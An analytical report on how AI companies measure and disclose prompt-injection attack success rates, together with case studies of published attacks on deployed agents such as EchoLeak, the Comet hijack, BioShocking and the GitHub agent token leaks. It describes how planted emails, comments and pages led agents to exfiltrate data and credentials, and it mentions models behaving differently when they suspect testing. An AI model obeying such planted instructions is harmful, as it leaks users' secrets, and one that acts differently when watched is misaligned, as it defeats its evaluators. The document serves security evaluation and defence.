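| The attacking model | Yes | No, OpenAI withholds GPT-Red |

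Microsoft released more than 370,000 prompts from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which over 800 people attacked defences for an email assistant. So a company can publish attacks on a large scale when it thinks the research value outweighs the risk. Microsoft's release doesn't show that OpenAI should have published its newest attacks on Atlas, because contest prompts don't necessarily work on a product people are using. Publishing the Atlas attacks could also endanger users of other companies' agents even after OpenAI had fixed its own, because attacks that break strong models tend to work on weaker ones.

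The case for hiding success rates is much weaker. A high rate might draw attackers to a vulnerable product, but they can easily discover the weakness by trying attacks themselves. Google published its poor calendar result for Gemini 2.5 without giving instructions for the attack. In March 2026 OpenAI went further and published the text of an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025, along with the user's request and the attack's 50 per cent success rate in tests. A bad figure would embarrass a company, which is a commercial rather than a security reason to withhold it.

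Rapid changes to a company's defences aren't a good reason to withhold success rates either, because the company can attach a date and a version to each figure, as it would for any other test. If the defences change so quickly that a success rate is out of date by the time the company publishes it, the same is true of the company's statement that a hardened model protects all users.

OpenAI could have named the old and new models in Atlas and given the date of the switch. It could also have reported how often each model failed against attacks kept out of training, for a stated number of attempts, and how many ordinary tasks each completed. It could have done this without publishing any attack text or reasoning traces. Readers would still have had to trust OpenAI's choice of attacks and its scoring, but they would have had a specific claim to test while the product still existed.

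## Attack success rates in company reports and how to read them

In November 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates for its browser agent. A month later, OpenAI announced its hardened Atlas model without giving any. Most such figures appear in system cards, the reports companies publish on a model's tests and safeguards at release. Rates for the same model can differ more than a hundredfold from one test to another, so readers learn very little from a percentage quoted without its test.

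### The November 2025 figures

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages, click and type in the user's browser. In November 2025, Anthropic tested it against an automated attacker. The attacker combined injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each simulated web environment. Anthropic tested each model without the extension's safeguards, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones.

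| Model | Alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate by 42 per cent without safeguards and by about 30 per cent with either set of safeguards. The improved safeguards cut it by 80 to 86 per cent with either model. The safeguards therefore contributed much more than the model to the 1.4 per cent success rate.

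Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 against prompt injections by placing them in simulated web pages and using reinforcement learning to reward the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. But Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4 in other ways, so even the 42 per cent doesn't measure the effect of that training alone.

### The same model against better attackers

Within a year the test had become too easy. According to Anthropic's 2026 post *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, none of the test's attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without safeguards. Anthropic replaced it with a test that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. It also ran the older Opus 4.5 on the new test, so the two tests can be compared.

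| Claude Opus 4.5 | First test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| With the best safeguards of November 2025 | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Reduction due to safeguards | 82% | 5% |

The two tests used different attacks and environments. Opus 4.5 ran without extended thinking in November and with it in the new test, and Anthropic changed the grader that decides whether an attack succeeded. The results therefore don't show that the extension was twelve times as vulnerable as Anthropic had said.

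The increase can't be due to the change in grading. The November grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, as Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.5 system card, so the old figure of 1.4 per cent was, if anything, too high. The new grading includes a manual review of successful attacks and makes fewer such mistakes.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that professionals wrote better attacks. The thinking setting might also explain part of it, since thinking made a later model, Opus 4.8, more vulnerable to the new attacks. But thinking had made Opus 4.5 less vulnerable in Anthropic's earlier tests of coding and computer use.

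The 1.4 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the risk from an attacker who recombines known techniques, but a poor estimate of the risk from a skilled person looking for new ones. The last row of the table is more worrying, because safeguards that had stopped four-fifths of otherwise successful attacks in the first test stopped almost none in the second, and the remaining difference of 0.9 points could be chance. Like a hardened model, a classifier learns from a finite collection of attacks and can fail when the attacks change.

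Both tests count only the attacks that the model saw. Anthropic says that fewer of the new attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached later models, because its actions more often kept it from encountering the planted text. Leaving out unseen attacks makes sense for measuring resistance, but the resulting rate overstates the danger of a planted page to someone whose agent might never open it.

### What the models contribute and what the safeguards contribute

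Anthropic introduced the new test in the system card for Opus 4.8. It has 129 simulated environments with ten attempts in each, and a program checks whether the harmful action took place. Later cards give each model's results without safeguards and with the strongest set of safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode.

Auto mode has two layers. Probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal representations, scan each page or email the agent retrieves and warn the model about likely injections. Before each action, a separate classifier compares it with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match.

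The table combines figures from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. It shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with thinking switched on. A dash means the figure does not appear in any of the three cards.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards at Opus 4.8's release | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 1.16% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
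| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | – | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | – | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | – | 0% |

The newer safeguards alone lowered the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 23.6 to 1.16 per cent, since the model and the attacks stayed the same. The column without safeguards shows how the models themselves differ. There, attacks succeeded about 55 times as often against Sonnet 4.6 as against Sonnet 5, and about nine times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5.

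Anthropic says it trains its models on a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. This training may well be the main cause of these gains. But attacks succeeded five times as often against Mythos 5 as against its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so a larger library evidently doesn't make every new model more resistant. The three cards don't compare any model with a version of itself that lacked the training.

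The differences between models disappear in auto mode. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed in nearly a third of attempts and Sonnet 5 in fewer than one in a hundred, but both score 0 per cent with the safeguards on. A rate for the protected product is therefore almost no evidence of how well the training worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly points out that Opus 5's zero depends on auto mode. Likewise, Opus 4.8's 31.5 per cent doesn't measure any user's risk in Claude Cowork, where Anthropic ran the later tests, because Cowork always uses at least the probes.

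Fable 5 did slightly worse than the others, with an attack success rate of 0.3 per cent with the probes and the action classifier. If the test was its usual size, that is about four successful attempts out of 1,290. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says they all occurred in low-severity scenarios.

The professional red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so every other model in the table looks somewhat better than it would under direct attack. Anthropic cautions that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. Opus 5's 3.70 per cent therefore measures how well attacks developed on an older model carry over to a newer one. In the Arena contest, attacks carried over poorly from weaker models to stronger ones, so red-teamers who worked directly on Opus 5 would probably succeed more often.

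The safeguards' results call for the same caution, because Anthropic doesn't say in its descriptions of the browser test whether the red-teamers had to get past the probes while writing their attacks. If they worked against the unprotected model, they had no reason to disguise their text from a detector. Auto mode's zero success rate might then not hold against attackers who did disguise their text, just as the November safeguards failed against stronger attacks.

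### A model that became easier to attack

A company can also accept a higher attack success rate in return for a more useful agent. In Anthropic's computer-use test, single attack attempts succeeded 0.46 per cent of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.14 per cent against its successor, Opus 4.8. In its coding test, the rate rose from 2.34 to 7.03 per cent.

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 strikes a better trade-off between robustness and false positives because it less often mistakes harmless content for an attack and disrupts legitimate work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the card, guesses that Anthropic removed some of the relevant training because that training had encouraged dishonesty. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since an agent that treats every instruction in a README file as hostile would not be very useful. But the card's section on prompt injection gives no false-positive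 rate for either model, so readers can see the loss in security but can't check how much false positives fell.

Sonnet 5 may illustrate the opposite choice. It had the lowest attack success rate in the browser test without safeguards. Anthropic's staff complained during pilot use that it was oversensitive to suspected injections, but nobody has shown that this is connected to the low rate.

### From 0.19 to 31.5 per cent

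Anthropic's cards contain at least four single-attempt success rates for Opus 4.8 with thinking on and no safeguards.

| Test | What counts as one attempt | Single attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week bug bounty | Any valid attempt by a participant | 0.19% | – |
| Gray Swan's fixed benchmark | One attack that had worked on several models | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
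| Coding | An attempt by a program trained against older Claude models | 7.03% | 57.5% within 200 attempts |
| Browser | An attack that professionals had developed against Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 62.8% within 10 attempts |

The highest single-attempt rate is about 166 times the lowest, but all four rates could be correct. Participants in the table's bounty, which Gray Swan hosted, submitted many poor attacks along with a few good ones, and every failure lowered the rate. The browser test started from attacks that skilled people had already refined against a similar model. The tasks also differed, since the bounty had no browser scenarios.

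A company could quote 0.19 per cent to look good, while a critic could quote 62.8 per cent. The browser figures, together with the figure for the safeguards the product actually uses, are more relevant to someone deciding whether to let an agent browse unsupervised. The bounty better shows how often an ordinary attempt by a paid attacker works against the model.

Attack success also varied by task for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat noted that attacks on it never succeeded in the coding test. In the computer-use test with thinking on, they succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.6 card that it had obtained a stronger attacker for the computer-use test, so some of the difference comes from the attacker rather than the task. VentureBeat is therefore wrong to describe this as the same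 attack moved to a different setting.

### Tests that reach zero

Opus 4.6's perfect score in the coding test turned out to be weak evidence of security, because it reflected the limits of one attacker. That attacker was Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts in each scenario. When Shade could no longer break Anthropic's latest models, the two companies trained a stronger version against older Claude models, including Opus 4.6. The new version broke Opus 4.7, a later model, in 60 per cent of scenarios with thinking on and 92.5 per cent with it off.

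Anthropic also retired the first computer-use test after Opus 4.5 with thinking scored zero on it. It retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks from an earlier contest, because Anthropic's models were close to the best possible score. Attacks still succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking in 9.6 per cent of ART's scenarios within 100 attempts. But the benchmark has only 19 scenarios for indirect injection, too few to distinguish reliably between models with low rates.

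In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI too dropped two older injection tests, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling, because recent models had saturated them. But a little over two months earlier, NeuralTrust, a security company, had reported that the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 0.910 on function calling. GPT-6 Astra may have closed that gap, but its card doesn't give a score on the old test.

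Retiring an easy test is sensible, because it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. But a company's published rates can fall to zero, jump when a harder test is introduced, and fall again, without showing how much safer its models have become. Running an older model on the new test solves most of this problem. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November, and the attacks succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent against Opus 5.

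Even a zero on a current test leaves some statistical room for failure. Opus 5 in auto mode had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Suppose that the scenarios are independent, and that an attacker with ten attempts can break a share $p$ of all scenarios of this kind. The chance of seeing no failures in 129 is $(1-p)^{129}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

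$$(1-p)^{129} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3 \text{ per cent}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the test rules out only true rates above about 2.3 per cent of scenarios. This limit is based on scenarios rather than individual attempts because the ten attempts in each environment are not independent. If the model resists a planted text once, it will probably resist it again. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would wrongly give a limit one-tenth as large.

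The 2.3 per cent figure also applies only to attacks like those in the test. It accounts for chance in the selection of 129 scenarios from a larger pool, but not for attackers who devise better attacks than the pool's creators did. The first browser test also produced zeros, and this kind of calculation could not have predicted that Opus 4.5 would score 17.6 per cent on the next one.

### What happens with more attempts

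When Opus 4.5 came out, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single attack on the model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds would be $1-(1-0.047)^k$.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported |
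|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attempts in scenario $i$ each succeed with probability $p_i$, the share of $n$ scenarios broken after $k$ attempts is on average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

This is lower than the simple formula gives when the $p_i$ differ and $k$ is above 1, because extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that are already broken or nearly impossible to break. For example, if 37 per cent of scenarios never break and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5 per cent chance of success, the overall success rates are about 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. This crude model fits the Opus 4.5 figures well.

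In that example, an attacker with a thousand attempts would get no further. But other mixtures fit the three numbers about as well, including some in which attacks would eventually succeed in the remaining, more difficult scenarios. Readers can't tell from the published figures which case is true, and the difference matters a great deal for a product that attackers can probe for months.

The apparent gap between models also depends on the number of attempts. In Anthropic's chart, which Willison reproduced, the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro is 12.5 per cent after one attempt and 92.0 per cent after 100. Gemini looks 2.7 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 after one attempt, but only about 1.5 times as vulnerable after 100.

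The 63 per cent also covers more than indirect injection. The chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", and the figures seem to come from a version of ART that adds jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports a rate of 16.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, using only the indirect attacks. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors by then, which may explain some of the gap, but the mix of attacks is probably the main reason.

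Including direct attacks in an overall success rate can make a model look better. TechRepublic reported that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones. A general "prompt injection" rate can therefore be too high or too low for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives two results for indirect injection. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks from GPT-Red, compared with 96.23 per cent for what appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of about 18.

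OpenAI trained Astra with the same GPT-Red approach, so this result measures resistance to the kind of attacker Astra was trained against. In a similar test, CoER's defender resisted the attackers it had trained with much better than an outside attacker. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had not generated any training data. It doesn't describe doing the same for indirect injection.

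The second result uses attacks from Gray Swan's public contests. Within 15 attempts, attackers broke Astra in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.0 per cent. This is better evidence than the internal test because people outside OpenAI wrote the attacks.

That 8.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 2.0 per cent that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, also after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, because the companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810 from the first quarter and April. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one model that both companies report, scores 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's version and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's, although updates to Sol between the tests could also have contributed to the difference.

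If OpenAI's version is harder for every model in the same proportion, Astra would score roughly

$$8.5 \times \frac{20.0}{27.0} \approx 6.3 \text{ per cent}$$

on Anthropic's version, which would still be about three times Opus 5's rate. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5 without any. Claude's lead on these attacks therefore looks real, though the adjustment is too rough to say how large it is.

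Attack selection can distort such rankings as well. Gray Swan's contestants had attacked some of the models directly, including Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic warns that the results for those two are not comparable with the rest. A good result on this benchmark also does not guarantee a good one elsewhere. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic highlights Mythos 5's result on a Gray Swan benchmark as the best so far, but the same model had the 29.7 per cent failure rate in the browser. Fable 5 scored 2.8 per cent after 15 attempts on the newer benchmark, according to The Decoder.

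These rates may not hold for later models with similar names. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's disclosure that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, after which OpenAI adjusted when they refuse. Jailbreaks are a different attack, so this isn't evidence that injections work better on GPT-6.2, but it is a reason to measure again. The 2.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor's benchmark, which uses different attacks and tasks from both companies' tests, so it can't show how Gemini compares with Astra or Opus 5.

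Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 6 per cent of runs of the company's most realistic test for misuse and misalignment, and that the model's internal representations largely separated tests from real use. Neither finding comes from an injection test, but a model that suspects it is being tested might treat a planted instruction more warily than it would in a real inbox, and the measured attack success rate would then be too low.

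### Questions to ask about any attack success rate

Six questions make a published rate much easier to interpret. The table applies them to two of the best results, Opus 5's 0 per cent in the browser and Astra's 99.79 per cent against GPT-Red. It uses what the companies disclose in the sections of their cards that cover these tests.

| Question | Opus 5, 0% of attacks succeeded | GPT-6 Astra, 99.79% resisted |
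|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | Both single attempts and whole scenarios | Single queries to the model |
| How many attempts did the attacker get? | Ten per scenario | Not stated |
| Where did the attacks come from? | Professional red-teamers who worked against Opus 4.7 | OpenAI's own attacking model |
| Which safeguards were on? | Probes and the action classifier | Not stated |
| Who or what judged success? | A program that checks the simulated environment | Not stated |
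| Did the company train on the attacks? | Not on these 129 environments | It trained with the same kind of attacker and doesn't say which attacks it kept out |

Anthropic only partly answers the last question. It says that the models never saw the test environments in training, but it also adds newly successful attacks to the library it uses to train both models and safeguards. That library could therefore include attacks by the same red-teamers that resemble those in the test, and the model or the probes might have learned the red-teamers' habits.

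When a company doesn't answer some of these questions, the safest use of its figures is to compare two models within the same table. An undisclosed grader or attempt budget probably affected both models similarly, unless the attacks came from a contest or red team that had targeted only one of them.

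## Attacks found in deployed products

When a company tests its own product, it chooses the attacks and the environment. A security researcher who attacks the finished product faces the model and all its safeguards, as a criminal would. Researchers have published several successful attacks on finished products since 2025. A company's response to such an attack is relevant to whether adversarial training works if the company retrained the model, but not if it removed a tool.

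### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee a single email and later receive confidential data from Copilot. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to read the email, and required no clicks.

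*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack of the same name, describes three safeguards that failed. A classifier for injections let the attacker's email through because it looked like ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed some of them. A browser policy against loading images from unapproved sites failed because a Microsoft service on the approved list could fetch the attacker's address. Copilot's model also followed the planted instructions, so any resistance it had to them failed too.

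Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a record of it in June under the public vulnerability number CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. A copy of the record, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists exploitation as "none", but that entry dates from within an hour of the record's publication, so it doesn't reflect anything learned later.

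Another copy, from GCVE (2025), marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft could therefore fix it for every customer at once, but customers can't compare the versions before and after the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content, and that it reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's outside communications. The first measure is a filter and the second is a change in permissions, so neither retrains the model.

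### Browsers that act for their users

In July 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that a comment on a Reddit page could hijack Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet gave the attacker the user's email address and a one-time passcode, which were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A second fix appeared to work in August. After publishing the flaw, Brave tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped attacks of this kind.

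*Agentic Browser Security*, Brave's own report by Chaikin and Sahib, gives this timeline but doesn't describe what Perplexity changed. When Brave disclosed two more bugs in October, Willison noted that Brave's post didn't make clear whether the companies had fixed them.

The security company LayerX demonstrated a broader attack, which it calls BioShocking, on six products, including Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The attack uses a web page designed as a game in which wrong answers win, and the agent comes to treat stealing login credentials as another move in the game. All six agents copied the credentials, though LayerX used a harmless test file.

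The testers had told each agent to solve the puzzle, so following the page's instructions was part of the user's task. This made the attack easier than one hidden in an email that the user only wants summarised. But playing a game doesn't require the player's work credentials, and training is supposed to give agents the judgement to recognise that.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the three smaller companies did not reply (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

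LayerX reported the Atlas flaw on 30 October 2025, the month Atlas launched. *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Babu, 2025), published the same day, described other early findings, including prompt injection and corruption of the browser's memory. These demonstrations came before OpenAI's December hardening, so they are not evidence that the hardening failed. It is also unclear from the word "fixed" whether the hardened model solved the problem or OpenAI changed something else.

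LayerX submitted the Claude report on 26 January 2026, two months after Anthropic had published its attack success rates for the extension, which makes it the clearest of these cases in which an attack worked after a company had announced hardening. The report doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because even the lowest of them was above zero. LayerX also doesn't name the model or say how many attempts it made. If LayerX is right that the patch failed, that is more worrying, because a known attack should be the easiest kind to train against or block.

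### Coding agents with access to secrets

The best-documented case of 2026 involves three agents that work on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. Security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, hijacked all three by planting text in the titles and comments that outsiders can add to a project. The agents then exposed access keys and tokens, which would let a thief use paid services or act on the project in its owner's name.

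Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that GitHub had put three safeguards around its agent in addition to the defences in the model and prompt. Guan got past all of them.

Anthropic rated the flaw as critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked one tool and added a warning that the product was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's system prompt. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

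Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that neither Anthropic nor Google had addressed the underlying problem, because their agents still had more powerful tools than they needed. He thought a reworded attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, but had not tried a full bypass since the fix.

Guan made his first report in October 2025 and attacked Google's agent later, months after Google had announced that it had hardened Gemini 2.5. But neither article identifies the Gemini model he attacked, so the case can't be counted as a failure of Gemini 2.5. According to Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, Anthropic replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", even though the company trains its models to resist such attacks. A customer who had read only about the models might reasonably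 have expected the tool to be safer than it was.

### A restriction with a gap

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the damage a prompt injection can do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it disables some tools and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages to keep stolen data from being sent out. It doesn't make the model more resistant to injections, and OpenAI warns on its help page, quoted in Willison (2026), that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers.

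ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode became available to ordinary accounts in June 2026, and OpenAI had to fix it on 18 September. The security company Check Point had found that ChatGPT's feature for previewing web pages could open a window outside the mode's restrictions. In the desktop app, chats could leak without the user clicking on anything, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

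This product also failed after its maker had announced stronger protection. The fault was in the app, not the model, so the failure is not evidence against adversarial training. It does show the limits of safeguards outside the model. A rule that no data may leave depends on the software that enforces it, and one overlooked feature can break it. But such a gap is an ordinary software bug that programmers can find and close.

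### What the companies changed

| Product | Reported response | Was it retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Removal of some links and images, and options to restrict outside communications | Not as far as the reported changes show |
| Comet (Brave's report) | Two fixes that Brave found incomplete | Unknown |
| Atlas (BioShocking) | "Fixed" | Unknown |
| Claude for Chrome (BioShocking) | A patch that failed, according to LayerX | Unknown |
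| Claude Code Security Review | One tool blocked and a warning in the documentation | No |
| Gemini CLI Action | New warnings in the system prompt | No |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Classed as a known limitation | No retraining reported |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | Repair of the preview flaw | No, the flaw was in the app |

When a company's fix is publicly known, the company changed a filter, a prompt, a permission or ordinary software. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do train on reported attacks, but that training may happen months later, and outsiders can't connect it to a particular report. Changing a permission is also faster than retraining a model, so it is a sensible first response even for a company that believes in training.

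Outside researchers also gave advice on permissions. Brave recommended asking users to confirm sensitive actions and keeping agents separate from ordinary browsing. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

### From demonstrations to criminal attacks

All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, but reports sometimes fail to distinguish demonstrations from actual harm. For example, the OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, calls the harm "direct and realized", although LayerX had stolen only its own test file.

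The best evidence on planted text in the wild comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 8 \text{ pages in a million}.$$

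The sites' owners had written about four-fifths of these instructions. Common aims across the wider dataset were to protect content from AI systems, identify bots or improve a reputation. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise such pages, the smaller models obeyed the instructions at most 8 per cent of the time, and less often when the page kept its original structure.

These results suggest that most planted text on the open web is crude and has little to do with theft. But searching for known phrases finds crude attacks more easily than subtle ones. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which even Microsoft's classifier classified as normal, and a search of public pages doesn't cover private email.

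Google's scan, published in April 2026, also looked for known patterns, so it has a similar limitation. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it mostly found individual authors running experiments or pranks, though some sites tried to make agents delete the user's files. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the scan left out social media, where a stranger can easily post text on a page that many people visit.

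Security vendors, which sell protection against these attacks, report more alarming findings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Check Point recorded a fivefold rise in detected injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of the prompts it observed.

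Check Point's share is more than a thousand times the share of web pages in the academic study, but the two figures measure different things, and neither measures how many attacks succeeded. Check Point counted prompts that its software flagged, while the study counted pages whether or not any agent reads them. Detections may also rise because detectors improve or the vendor gains customers.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents.

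### Why published cases can't give a failure rate

A successful attack on a product proves that its combined defences failed at least once. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many attacks failed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that ShadowLeak, a theft of Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, worked in 100 per cent of its finders' repeated tests. That figure applies only to the email they chose, and other malicious emails might work less often.

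A product with no published exploits isn't necessarily safe either. Suppose that $N$ attacks on it succeed, that victims or researchers notice a share $a$ of them, that they report a share $b$ of those, and that a share $c$ of the reports becomes public. The number of public cases is then

$$K = N\,a\,b\,c.$$

If $a$ is 5 per cent, $b$ is 50 per cent and $c$ is 20 per cent, there are 200 successful attacks for every public case. These shares are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but there is good reason to think each is well below 100 per cent.

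Victims often see little sign of an attack. An EchoLeak victim would have seen what looked like a broken image. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data was sent out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on its own network. Contest participants who had to hide their attacks from the user often succeeded.

Companies can also settle reports privately. Guan received bounties (payments for reporting flaws) from all three companies, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* notes that none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on vulnerable versions and might never find out. According to aicentral's *open sesame*, Perplexity silently disabled a risky feature of Comet after researchers made it public.

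Researchers have less reason to report a prompt injection if the bounty programme excludes such attacks or the company decides that the particular injection isn't a security flaw. Perplexity at first classified another LayerX report as having no security impact, and GitHub initially told Guan that his attack was a known issue it couldn't reproduce. Such decisions are sometimes correct, since many reports are mistaken or trivial. In the first year of Google's bounties for generative AI, about one in six of more than 140 reports led to a fix. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes this rate as similar to that for Google's other products.

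LayerX and Check Point have an incentive to disclose attacks because striking demonstrations bring them publicity. The public therefore probably hears about a larger share of researchers' successes than of criminals'. Reporting may become harder for researchers, however. In August 2026, as AI tools greatly increased the number of bug reports companies received, Apple limited how many each researcher could submit, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*.

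## What outsiders can verify and what companies must disclose

A researcher who hijacks a product usually can't tell whether the company had trained the model on similar attacks. If the company later fixes the problem, she usually can't tell whether it retrained the model or only filtered out her text. What she can find out depends on her access, and companies give very different access to the public, paying developers and invited testers.

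### Four success rates

To check a claim that a hardened model is harder to hijack, a tester would run the same attacks, with the same limit on attempts, on four versions of the agent. Each letter in the table is an attack success rate.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | $a$ | $b$ |
| Hardened model | $c$ | $d$ |

The model itself improves by $a-c$, and users with the same safeguards in place get an improvement of $b-d$. A person using the current product can estimate only $d$. A low $d$ could come from good training alone or from a good filter alone.

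Even $a-c$ includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two models. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, the company would need a second model, built the same way as the hardened one but without the attacks in its training data. If attacks succeed against this second model at a rate $c'$, the effect of the training is $c'-c$. Google published $a$ and $c$ for Gemini, and Anthropic published all four rates for its Chrome extension in November 2025, but neither company published $c'$.

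### What a user of the public product can test

Anyone with an account can test the agent by planting a prompt injection in their own mailbox and asking for a summary, though they learn much less from a failed attack than from a successful one.

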